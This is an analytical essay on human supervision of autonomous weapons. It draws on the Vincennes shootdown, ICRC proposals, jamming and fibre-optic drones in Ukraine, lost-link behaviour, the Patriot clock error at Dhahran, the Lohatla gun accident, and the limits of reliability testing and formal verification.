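On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late and carried about 290 people. Bandar Abbas served both civilian and military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes after takeoff from the ship's computer recordings and the crew's testimony.

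The ship's Aegis combat system picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, another operator received a military identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuits. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator had selected the airliner on the radar, but the identification device did not follow it automatically and kept checking for signals near the airfield for almost 90 seconds.

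Around this time the cruiser's forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew ran the battle. The crew radioed warnings to the aircraft and got no answer. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this.

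Rogers had told a superior that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles, but held off when the aircraft reached that range. Then reports came that it was descending and gaining speed. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed everyone on board.

| | What the Aegis recordings show | What the crew believed |
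|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military mode linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside the airway, some 3 nautical miles from its centre line | Unlike an airliner's, and apparently turning to attack |

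The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if its data had been his only information. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the inquiry that the system could not identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

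### How a climb became a descent

The recordings differed so much from the testimony that Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. After the F-14 report, one operator was convinced that a fighter was attacking, called out that the plane was descending whenever the circuit was free, and was shouting by the end. The console directly in front of the senior air defence officer would have shown that the plane was climbing, but the officer passed the reports to Rogers without checking it. The large displays that Rogers and the senior officers used could not show altitude.

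The crew's memories then made the evidence less reliable. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one could not get the figure out of their mind. According to the recordings, the airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Another, less psychological explanation is a mix-up over track numbers. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, that the airliner's first track number was 4474, which the computers soon replaced with 4131. They then gave 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines the same possibility.

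The inquiry ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link. But its timeline shows a Vincennes operator briefly selecting an aircraft numbered 4474, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. A reused number could have started the false report, and stress would explain why nobody checked it.

General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had decided the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching at five or six miles a minute and not answering.

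The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a partial comparison. Its commander, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that Vincennes's crew had better information and did not pass on his judgment. Sides was not fighting gunboats, which supports the stress explanation, but the aircraft was not heading for Sides either, so a mistake would have been less dangerous for Carlson's ship.

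Some of the disorder was also avoidable, because a commander can sometimes choose not to enter a fight. Cox reports that Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after gunboats fired near its helicopter. Other officers in the area believed that Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency.

Rogers had to turn a key before Vincennes could fire, so the ship was not under supervised autonomy, and doing nothing would have saved the airliner. If the ship had been set to fire unless someone objected, the same crew would have had to disbelieve one another to prevent the launch.

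The inquiry recommended showing altitude on the large displays, studying stress in such crews, and holding missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing. This check takes a few seconds and would have exposed the false report of a descent.

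### Open sea, front line and city

The inquiry also blamed the setting. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean, where few other aircraft fly near a warship. In the Gulf, 18 commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable waters, and more than a thousand airliners crossed each week. The ship's long-range radar normally gave its crew extra time, but they lost most of it because an airfield was so close.

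On the open ocean, a supervisor may have three or four objects to consider, and a ship identified as a warship will still be one hours later. Hiding is hard there, but an opponent can pose as a civilian. The inquiry records that Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used every identification mode, and that Iraqi aircraft used the airways on missions to attack ships. A crew therefore could not be certain that an aircraft behaving like an airliner was harmless, though it probably was.

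An empty front line has few civilians but more things that resemble targets. Wrecked tanks stay where they burned, and soldiers set up decoys and cover working vehicles with nets and branches. A person's status as a target changes quickly, as it did when the soldier in the wood laid down a rifle, while the status of armour changes slowly.

Keeping others out of an area makes it easier to assume that anyone inside is an enemy. In 1994 the United States was enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, which should have made the sky there about as orderly as a war allows. Two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Technology and Society recounts that one controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but another, who was talking to the fighter pilots, did not know.

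In a city, nearly every potential target is also an ordinary object. A van may carry mortar bombs in the morning and bread in the afternoon, and a flat is a military objective only while someone fires from its window. Fighters who wear civilian clothes and move between buildings blend in with residents. The ICRC concludes that a target's legal status must be likely to stay the same from activation to strike, which rules out most of what a city contains. Clutter also causes more machine errors, so a supervisor in a city has more mistakes to catch and is less likely to catch each one.

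### Weapons only where there are no civilians

The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. It says most of these weapons already operate in such situations or behind barriers that keep civilians out. The rule would spare supervisors the judgements people make worst in a hurry, such as whether a man carrying a long object is a fighter or whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive.

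Read literally, its wording would leave little beyond the high seas, deserts and some fortified positions, because even an empty farmhouse is a civilian object. A workable version would probably have to set a minimum distance from such buildings.

Somebody must also establish that civilians are absent. Aircraft can search open ground but not cellars, and heat sensors do not distinguish a family from a squad. An order to evacuate is weak evidence that civilians have gone, because some people are too old, too ill or too frightened to leave, and those who stay keep their legal protection. In the Gulf, the United States issued a formal notice in 1987 telling pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and identify themselves. Crowe complained that few airlines changed their routes. Vincennes sent ten warnings on distress frequencies, by Cox's count, but none on the air traffic control frequencies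 that the pilot was using.

Even a correct finding soon expires. How long it lasts depends on how far out the searchers looked and how fast a civilian could arrive:

time the finding lasts = width of the checked margin ÷ speed of the fastest arrival

Suppose a munition will search an area for ten minutes. If everyone nearby is walking at 5 kilometres per hour, it is enough to check for civilians within about 800 metres of the area. If cars can drive in at 60 kilometres per hour, the check has to extend 10 kilometres. A check of the airspace goes out of date almost immediately because aircraft move so fast. Iran Air Flight 655 went from 47 nautical miles away to 8 in about seven minutes.

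The main military objection is that defenders don't choose where they are attacked. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser into the crowded Gulf on the grounds that Iran's Silkworm missiles could be launched at a few minutes' notice and reach a ship within seconds. A ban on automatic defences wherever airliners fly would have left ships there with less protection against these missiles, the gravest threat they faced. An exception for ship defence seems justified if it covers only objects that move like missiles and so excludes an airliner flying at 385 knots.

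Another objection is that fighters would stay close to civilians to be safe from these weapons. Some would, as some do now, but they would gain little, because a commander could still attack them with a weapon that a person aims, subject to the ordinary rules. The objection that precise missiles are safer than pilots in cities does not apply to the proposal, because a missile that flies to a building chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

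The rule has one large gap: it does not cover protected people who are not civilians, such as wounded soldiers and military medics. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would close this gap. Without that ban, an autonomous attack in the woodland would comply with the rule even if it killed the surrendering soldier.

The restriction is worth adopting for attacks on vehicles and equipment, with a time limit based on the margin that the force has checked. It reduces the supervisor's task to noticing whether anyone has entered the area. But that still means watching for a rare event over a long period, which Mackworth's volunteers did badly after half an hour. Sensors along the edge of the area should therefore suspend the weapon whenever something crosses, and the supervisor should then decide whether it may resume.

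## A working means to stop the weapon

A supervisor can stop a weapon only if the order reaches it, just as a sensor at the edge of an area can suspend a weapon only if its signal reaches it. The supervisor has to receive a picture of the situation and send a command, and the weapon has to stop in time to prevent the harm. The ICRC's 2019 report specified that the communication link should be permanent for weapons operating at a distance.

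### The picture, the command and the weapon

The video feed and the command channel can fail separately. Video requires far more data than an order to stop, so a weak link may still deliver the order after the video has frozen, but the supervisor must then decide without seeing what is happening. If only the command channel fails, the supervisor can see a family walk up to the target but cannot stop the weapon.

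Defense One's 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* noted that a software "kill switch" works only if the communications link holds and the system still responds to commands. Patriot crews in 2003 could at least walk up to their equipment and disable it, but a malfunctioning weapon out of anyone's reach could go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it. The article also warned that an enemy who hacked a highly autonomous weapon would only have to change its general instructions, not fly it. To keep an enemy from sending false orders, designers have to make the weapon check that each order is genuine, but this check can also go wrong when a real order arrives.

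Networks make it harder to know where to send the order to stop. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari describes systems in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it and a separate weapon fires, with these roles changing according to circumstances. If a supervisor stops one launcher, the network might pass the target to another. The supervisor therefore needs a way to cancel the target across the whole network as well as to stop a particular weapon.

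Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its supervisor. It can carry on unless it receives an order to stop, or it can carry on only while it keeps receiving permission. With the first design, an enemy who jams the link leaves the weapon attacking unsupervised. The second design prevents this, but it lets the enemy stop the weapon just by jamming the link. Better radios make both problems rarer, but designers still have to choose which one to risk.

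### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when a stop order can reach the weapon and still prevent the harm. It depends on how the weapon does its damage.

| Weapon | What a stop order can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a ship | Prevent the next burst | Recall rounds already in the air |
| Drone that can break off | Turn the drone away until it is too close to miss | Help once the drone lacks room to turn |
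| Munition in its final dive | Steer it aside or disarm it, if the designer allowed for this and the link holds | Help in the last moments, or at any time after the link is lost |

A ship's gun has the most dependable link to its operator, who sits on the same ship and sends the order by cable. But its rounds reach the target almost immediately. The American Phalanx can fire 75 rounds a second, so a one-second delay may send another 75 rounds towards an aircraft that someone has just recognised as friendly. If the first burst hits, stopping the gun can protect only other aircraft.

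A drone that can break off its attack gives the supervisor more time to intervene. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off an attack shortly before impact.

Suppose the illustrative drone from the time budget, flying at 30 metres per second, needs 60 metres to turn away. The order takes a second to arrive, so the supervisor has to press the button at least three seconds before impact, when the drone is 90 metres from the target. If the link fails at 300 metres, the order must arrive ten seconds before impact, and the supervisor must send it a second earlier still:

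latest decision = time before impact when the link fails + transmission time = 10 + 1 = 11 seconds before impact

The supervisor needs 22 seconds to reach a decision and press the button. In an attack that starts from 900 metres, a working link allows 27 seconds after accounting for the drone's turn, which leaves five to spare. If the link is lost for the last 300 metres, the order must arrive before the link drops, while the drone could still turn. That gives the supervisor only 19 seconds, so the order comes three seconds too late.

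### Jamming over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how often links fail. Both armies rely on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera, and both jam the other side's signals with radio noise. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot.

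That figure is an upper limit on how many links were lost, since technical faults and pilots' mistakes also bring drones down. The link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres of the flight, which is also when the supervisor has the closest view of the target. Radio works best with a clear line between the drone and its pilot, and a drone diving at a vehicle drops behind trees, buildings and the curve of the ground. Jammers are also often mounted on or near the vehicles they protect.

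Engineers in both countries have responded by letting the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot picks a target, and software tracks it on camera and steers the drone into it, with or without a link to the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would be attractive. Bondar's figures imply that the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than two.

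A drone that only follows the target its pilot chose is not an autonomous weapon, because a person made the selection. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair of the expert group in Geneva made a similar distinction in September 2026. A weapon meets the group's definition only when the system decides what to attack within a class of targets, not when personnel have identified a particular formation themselves.

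The distinction is small in practice because the group's definition depends on capability. If the same drone can search for a new vehicle after losing sight of the original one, it meets the definition, regardless of how its pilot normally uses it. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade alone might turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

If the link fails, a weapon that keeps following a truck chosen by a person weakens human judgement less than one that searches for its own target, because somebody has looked at that truck. But nobody can cancel the attack if children then climb out, and the software has no instruction about children. It may also drift onto a similar vehicle alongside without anyone seeing.

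### A cable instead of a radio

Fibre-optic drones restore the pilot's link to the weapon. Russia began using them in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Each drone unspools a glass fibre about as thin as fishing line as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so radio jamming has no effect, and the pilot usually has a clear view until impact.

A longer spool of cable is heavier and leaves the drone less lift for its battery and explosive. In 2025 spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common, and longer ones were coming into use. The pilot has to fly gently and avoid doubling back, because the cable can snag on a branch or snap. Drones flying close together can cut one another's cables, so cables are poorly suited to swarms. They are also of little use for a munition that has to circle for hours or travel hundreds of kilometres.

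For supervision, though, the fibre drone is the best of these arrangements. It lets one person see the target and call off the attack when a radio-controlled drone would probably be out of contact. Its success in Ukraine also weakens the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, because fibre drones are an alternative at short range and both armies use thousands of them.

Communication remains difficult beyond the reach of a cable, and Defense One noted that it is hard under water even without jamming. Armed forces buy autonomous weapons largely for places where supervision is cut off. A stop button that works well in trials, where the radio works, may therefore fail in the conditions the weapon was bought for.

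### What the weapon does when nobody answers

The commander or the designer has to choose in advance what a weapon will do after losing contact.

| Response | Risk to civilians | Risk to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Nobody can react if the scene changes | Lowest, unless the target was wrong |
| Return | An armed drone may crash on the way or land among people | The target escapes, and the drone may reveal its launch site |
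| Loiter until the link returns | The danger continues, and the drone may run out of power over a village | The drone uses up its battery and the enemy can shoot it down |
| Self-deactivate | An unexploded charge remains on the ground | The weapon is lost, and the enemy may recover it |
| Self-destruct | The explosion and debris hit whatever is below | The weapon is lost |

None of these is always safe. The ICRC draws a comparison with a self-driving car, which could cause more harm by stopping immediately on a busy motorway than by carrying on. It adds that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and that handing control back to a person who has lost track of the situation can be catastrophic. An operator whose link returns three seconds before impact may be in that position.

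When a munition loses contact, a sequence of responses will usually work better than any single one. If it has not yet begun an attack, it could withdraw to open ground, wait there for a few minutes, then fly home or destroy itself over a place the commander has checked. A munition already diving has fewer options. It could turn away, but then an enemy could protect every vehicle with just a jammer. Continuing the attack is easy to justify if the target is a tank on an empty road but not if it is a truck in a town, so the commander should be able to set the response for each mission.

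The law has dealt with unattended weapons for over a century. The 1907 treaty on sea mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. It also forbids torpedoes that stay live after missing. A later protocol to the CCW, amended in 1996, defines three terms that now recur in discussions in Geneva. Self-destruction blows the munition up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as a battery.

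The protocol also sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. States were evidently able to agree on an acceptable failure rate for a very simple autonomous weapon.

### What Geneva asks for

The CCW draft of December 2025 accepted automatic mechanisms as an alternative to timely deactivation, but it set no comparable figure for how reliable they had to be or how soon they should act. A mechanism that acts after six hours would stop a munition from becoming a mine, but not from attacking people before then.

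The ICRC has loosened its position. In 2019 it called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but by 2025 it accepted reliable self-destruction or neutralisation instead.

The Pentagon's directive is more specific about lost links. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Under this rule, a Ukrainian-style drone could finish its dive but could not look for another truck. The rule does not apply to autonomous weapons, which must finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing.

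### Can limits replace intervention?

Several governments argue that a person can exercise enough judgement before launch. According to the United Nations transcript of the September debate, Israel said that people could exercise judgement without continuous supervision through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Canada said that people could take the necessary measures before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

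The argument is sound for some weapons. A limit on time and area reduces the chance that anything protected will turn up while nobody can intervene. Suppose that civilian vehicles matching the target profile enter an area at random, on average once an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during an unsupervised period is:

chance = 1 − e^(−arrivals per hour × hours)

| Unsupervised period | Chance that a matching civilian vehicle arrives |
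|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% |

Losing the link for ten seconds carries little risk here, but over six hours a civilian vessel that matches the target profile is almost certain to arrive. Stricter limits on targets also help. If the profile fits only one class of warship, almost no civilian vessels will match it, and the weapon can go without a link for much longer.

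The formula assumes that arrivals have nothing to do with the attack, which is wrong for people. Soldiers are most likely to surrender when a weapon is coming at them, and most likely to be wounded just after the first strike. A short period doesn't help much, because these events tend to happen within it. Limits set before launch are therefore a poor substitute for intervention when the targets are people, but a reasonable one when the targets are ships, radars and tanks away from civilians.

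Limits on time and area also work only if the weapon can keep to them. A clock is enough for a time limit, but to stay inside an area the weapon must track its position, and armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio links. Jamming that cuts the supervisor's link may therefore also cause the munition to cross the boundary that was supposed to make supervision unnecessary. A better safeguard is a time limit so short that the munition cannot leave the area even at full speed, though this leaves less time to search.

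Governments that rely on limits would also have to accept binding ones. The ICRC told the September session that the draft's measures set no maximum area or duration, and required only that users *can* limit an operation. The final text requires less. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) compared it with the June draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that states had not restored the limit on the number of engagements. They had also removed the bans on changing mission parameters without human approval and on using these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited.

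Israel had objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States thought the ban repeated the general duty to follow international law. Austria answered that the provision had long been in the text and no one had questioned it. The American objection has some force because the general rules still apply. But a commander who gives up the ability to intervene relies completely on a forecast, and the deleted ban would have explicitly prohibited launching without one.

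## Components that do not fail

A commander's forecast and a supervisor's stop order both depend on the weapon doing what its designers intended. Suppose a commander sets a munition to search for ten minutes, but its timer lets it search for forty. The timer has a fault, because it has departed from its specification. Now suppose the timer works, but the munition dives on a combine harvester whose heat and outline fit the target profile for a tank. This is a recognition error, because the munition has hit the wrong thing even though every component has met its specification.

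Engineers correct a fault by making the weapon match its specification, but correcting a recognition error may require a better specification, which may not be possible to write. A fault can also freeze the supervisor's screen, disable the stop button or corrupt the data the supervisor relies on, whereas the screen and button still work after a recognition error. The Patriot software that mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003 made a recognition error, because it was applying its criteria as written.

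Software does not wear out, unlike a pin or a chip, which can work for years and then break. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains that software faults are there from the start. Failures seem random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random.

Sound parts can also fail when they meet a situation that nobody tested. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the designers obviously knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

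### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to arithmetic in the battery's computer.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimal. The computer could store only 24 bits and dropped the rest, so according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, its value for a tenth of a second was wrong by about 0.000000095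 seconds. Over 100 hours this adds up:

error = 0.000000095 × 10 tenths per second × 3,600 seconds per hour × 100 hours ≈ 0.34 seconds

Patriot used the time to place its "range gate", the part of the sky where it would look for the missile next. It filtered out everything outside the gate. As the timing error grew, the gate moved away from the missile.

| Hours since the system started | Timing error | Approximate shift of the range gate |
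|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

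Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* attributes the miss to a slow clock combined with an incomplete software change. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the clock error was harmless as long as both times were wrong by nearly the same amount and the errors canceled. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

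The designers had built Patriot to fight aircraft over Europe and to move after a few hours in one place, so nobody had specified 100 hours of continuous running. Misuse is therefore a fair defence of the original software, but a poor defence of the half-finished correction.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They wrote a correction but did not work out when the system would stop tracking altogether, which they could have calculated by simple proportion. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

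A stop button doesn't help when a weapon fails to fire, but an informed operator could have prevented this failure by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The crew needed to know only that they had to do this at least every 20 hours. Even a working battery might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

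### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. The first reports suggested that the gun was out of control. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), the computerised gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it.

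The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account four days later. He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart. The one at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. The repaired gun then swung left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. A barrel of this type fires only about nine rounds a second, so that figure cannot be right. A later report gave eight shells in two seconds, which is possible.

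There were several competing explanations. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to air defence guns in the 1990s, suspected software and missing safeguards. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, and had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's thought a mechanical failure was more likely. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested that a shell jammed in the breech could have set off the other ammunition and spun the turret.

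The official board of inquiry found a broken connection between the gun's traverse gearbox and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out software and negligence, according to Engelbrecht (2008) in *Software acquitted*. Young still saw negligence because the gun apparently lacked end-stops, which would have cut its power and kept it from turning outside a set arc.

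The board's explanation has the best support, since inspectors found the same damage in other guns. Young's later complaint is compatible with it, because a broken pin could have let the gun swing and a missing end-stop could have let it swing far enough to hit the crew next to it.

Lekota said that the crews had set all the guns to manual, so the accident is weak evidence about autonomy and better evidence about what a supervisor can do when hardware breaks. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, even someone standing beside the gun had almost no chance to stop it.

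### How much a clean record is worth

According to Lekota, each of the eight guns had successfully fired between 500 and 800 rounds the day before, for a total of at least 4,000 rounds without an accident.

Suppose a weapon has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is where:

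(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. Therefore:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The number of clean trials needed grows quickly as the standard gets stricter:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

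The second row corresponds to the mine protocol's limit on mines that still work after 120 days. Three thousand trials are feasible for a cheap mine. At Lohatla, 4,000 rounds without a failure could at best have ruled out a failure rate above about one in 1,300 rounds. Even that bound would not really hold, because rounds from the same gun are not independent, since each one wears the same pins.

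No number of clean trials can bring the limit down to zero. Trials are also evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that testers must draw each case with the same probability that it has in real use. If the Army had run Patriot 30,000 times for one hour each, the range gate would have shifted by 7 metres every time, and Patriot would still have tracked every target. The tests would not have revealed that the system was certain to fail after running for a day.

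A good weapon can also fail the test. A weapon with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 meets a standard of one in 10,000, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing in advance the risk of rejecting a good system as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. If the tester accepts a 20 per cent risk of rejecting this weapon and a 5 per cent risk of passing one that only just misses the standard, the number of trials rises to about 200,000. The paper notes that collecting so many labelled cases takes a lot of time and suggests adding simulations, but these help only as far as they resemble the place where the weapon will be used.

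*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives 10,000 to 100,000 as the number of tests that classical statistics requires for safety systems that act only on demand. Armies can run that many tests on some components. But a failure rate of one in 10,000 may not be good enough. Scharre points out that a weapon with this rate could still attack friendly forces hundreds of times in a campaign if it encountered them millions of times.

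Stricter standards soon become impossible to test. Butler and Finelli consider a common requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

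Fixing each bug as it appears does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction to 0.26 per cent after the third. Three more corrections reduced it only to 0.08 per cent, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Every correction also creates a new program, so failure-free trials of the old one no longer fully count as evidence that the new one is reliable.

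Designers also cannot simply install three separately written programs and let them vote. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show that such programs fail independently. If each failed once in a thousand cases, independently of the others, at least two would fail together only about three times in a million. But different programmers may find the same cases hard, and their programs would then fail together more often.

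### Proof in place of trials

Formal verification avoids a limit of testing, which covers only the cases tried. Engineers write the specification in mathematical terms and then prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input, including those no tester thought of. A computer can check each step of the proof.

Formal verification could have caught the fault behind the Patriot failure at Dhahran if the specification had required the calculated time between two radar pulses to stay within 0.05 seconds of the true time, however long the system had been running. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour, so no proof was possible, and attempting one would have exposed the half-finished correction.

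But engineers who knew that batteries moved every few hours might have assumed in the proof that no battery runs for more than 12 hours. Under that assumption, the error would never have exceeded 0.041 seconds, and the proof would have succeeded. The proof would have been correct, but the battery would still have missed the Scud because it had been running for longer than 12 hours.

A proof about software cannot keep a pin from breaking, and it does little against recognition errors, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a surrendering soldier to check a program against. Verification suits the simpler parts that limit a weapon, such as its timer, the boundary of its search area and its response to a stop order. For instance, engineers could prove that once a genuine stop order reaches the weapon, the software will not send another firing command until an operator re-arms it, which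 may be the weapon's most valuable guarantee for a supervisor.

Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system for it. An army therefore cannot buy a weapon with its safety functions scattered through millions of lines of code and expect someone to verify it later. The functions that must not fail have to be in a small, separate program from the beginning.

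The labour of writing proofs has also long been an obstacle. AI systems that write proofs can reduce this labour and let engineers verify larger programs, but they do not solve the problem with the 12-hour assumption. Even a flawless proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and someone who knows how crews really use the weapon has to check those assumptions.

### Perrow and the submarines

In his theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, with no slack between one event and the next, so a failure spreads before anyone can react. Such accidents may still be rare.

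Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, and this shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

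For weapons, the theory implies that the damage a weapon can do before someone intervenes matters as much as how often it fails. Scharre compares several weapons that have the same faulty radar seeker. A HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only something near its target. A Harpy loitering munition searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can strike only once. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire them could keep attacking until it ran out.

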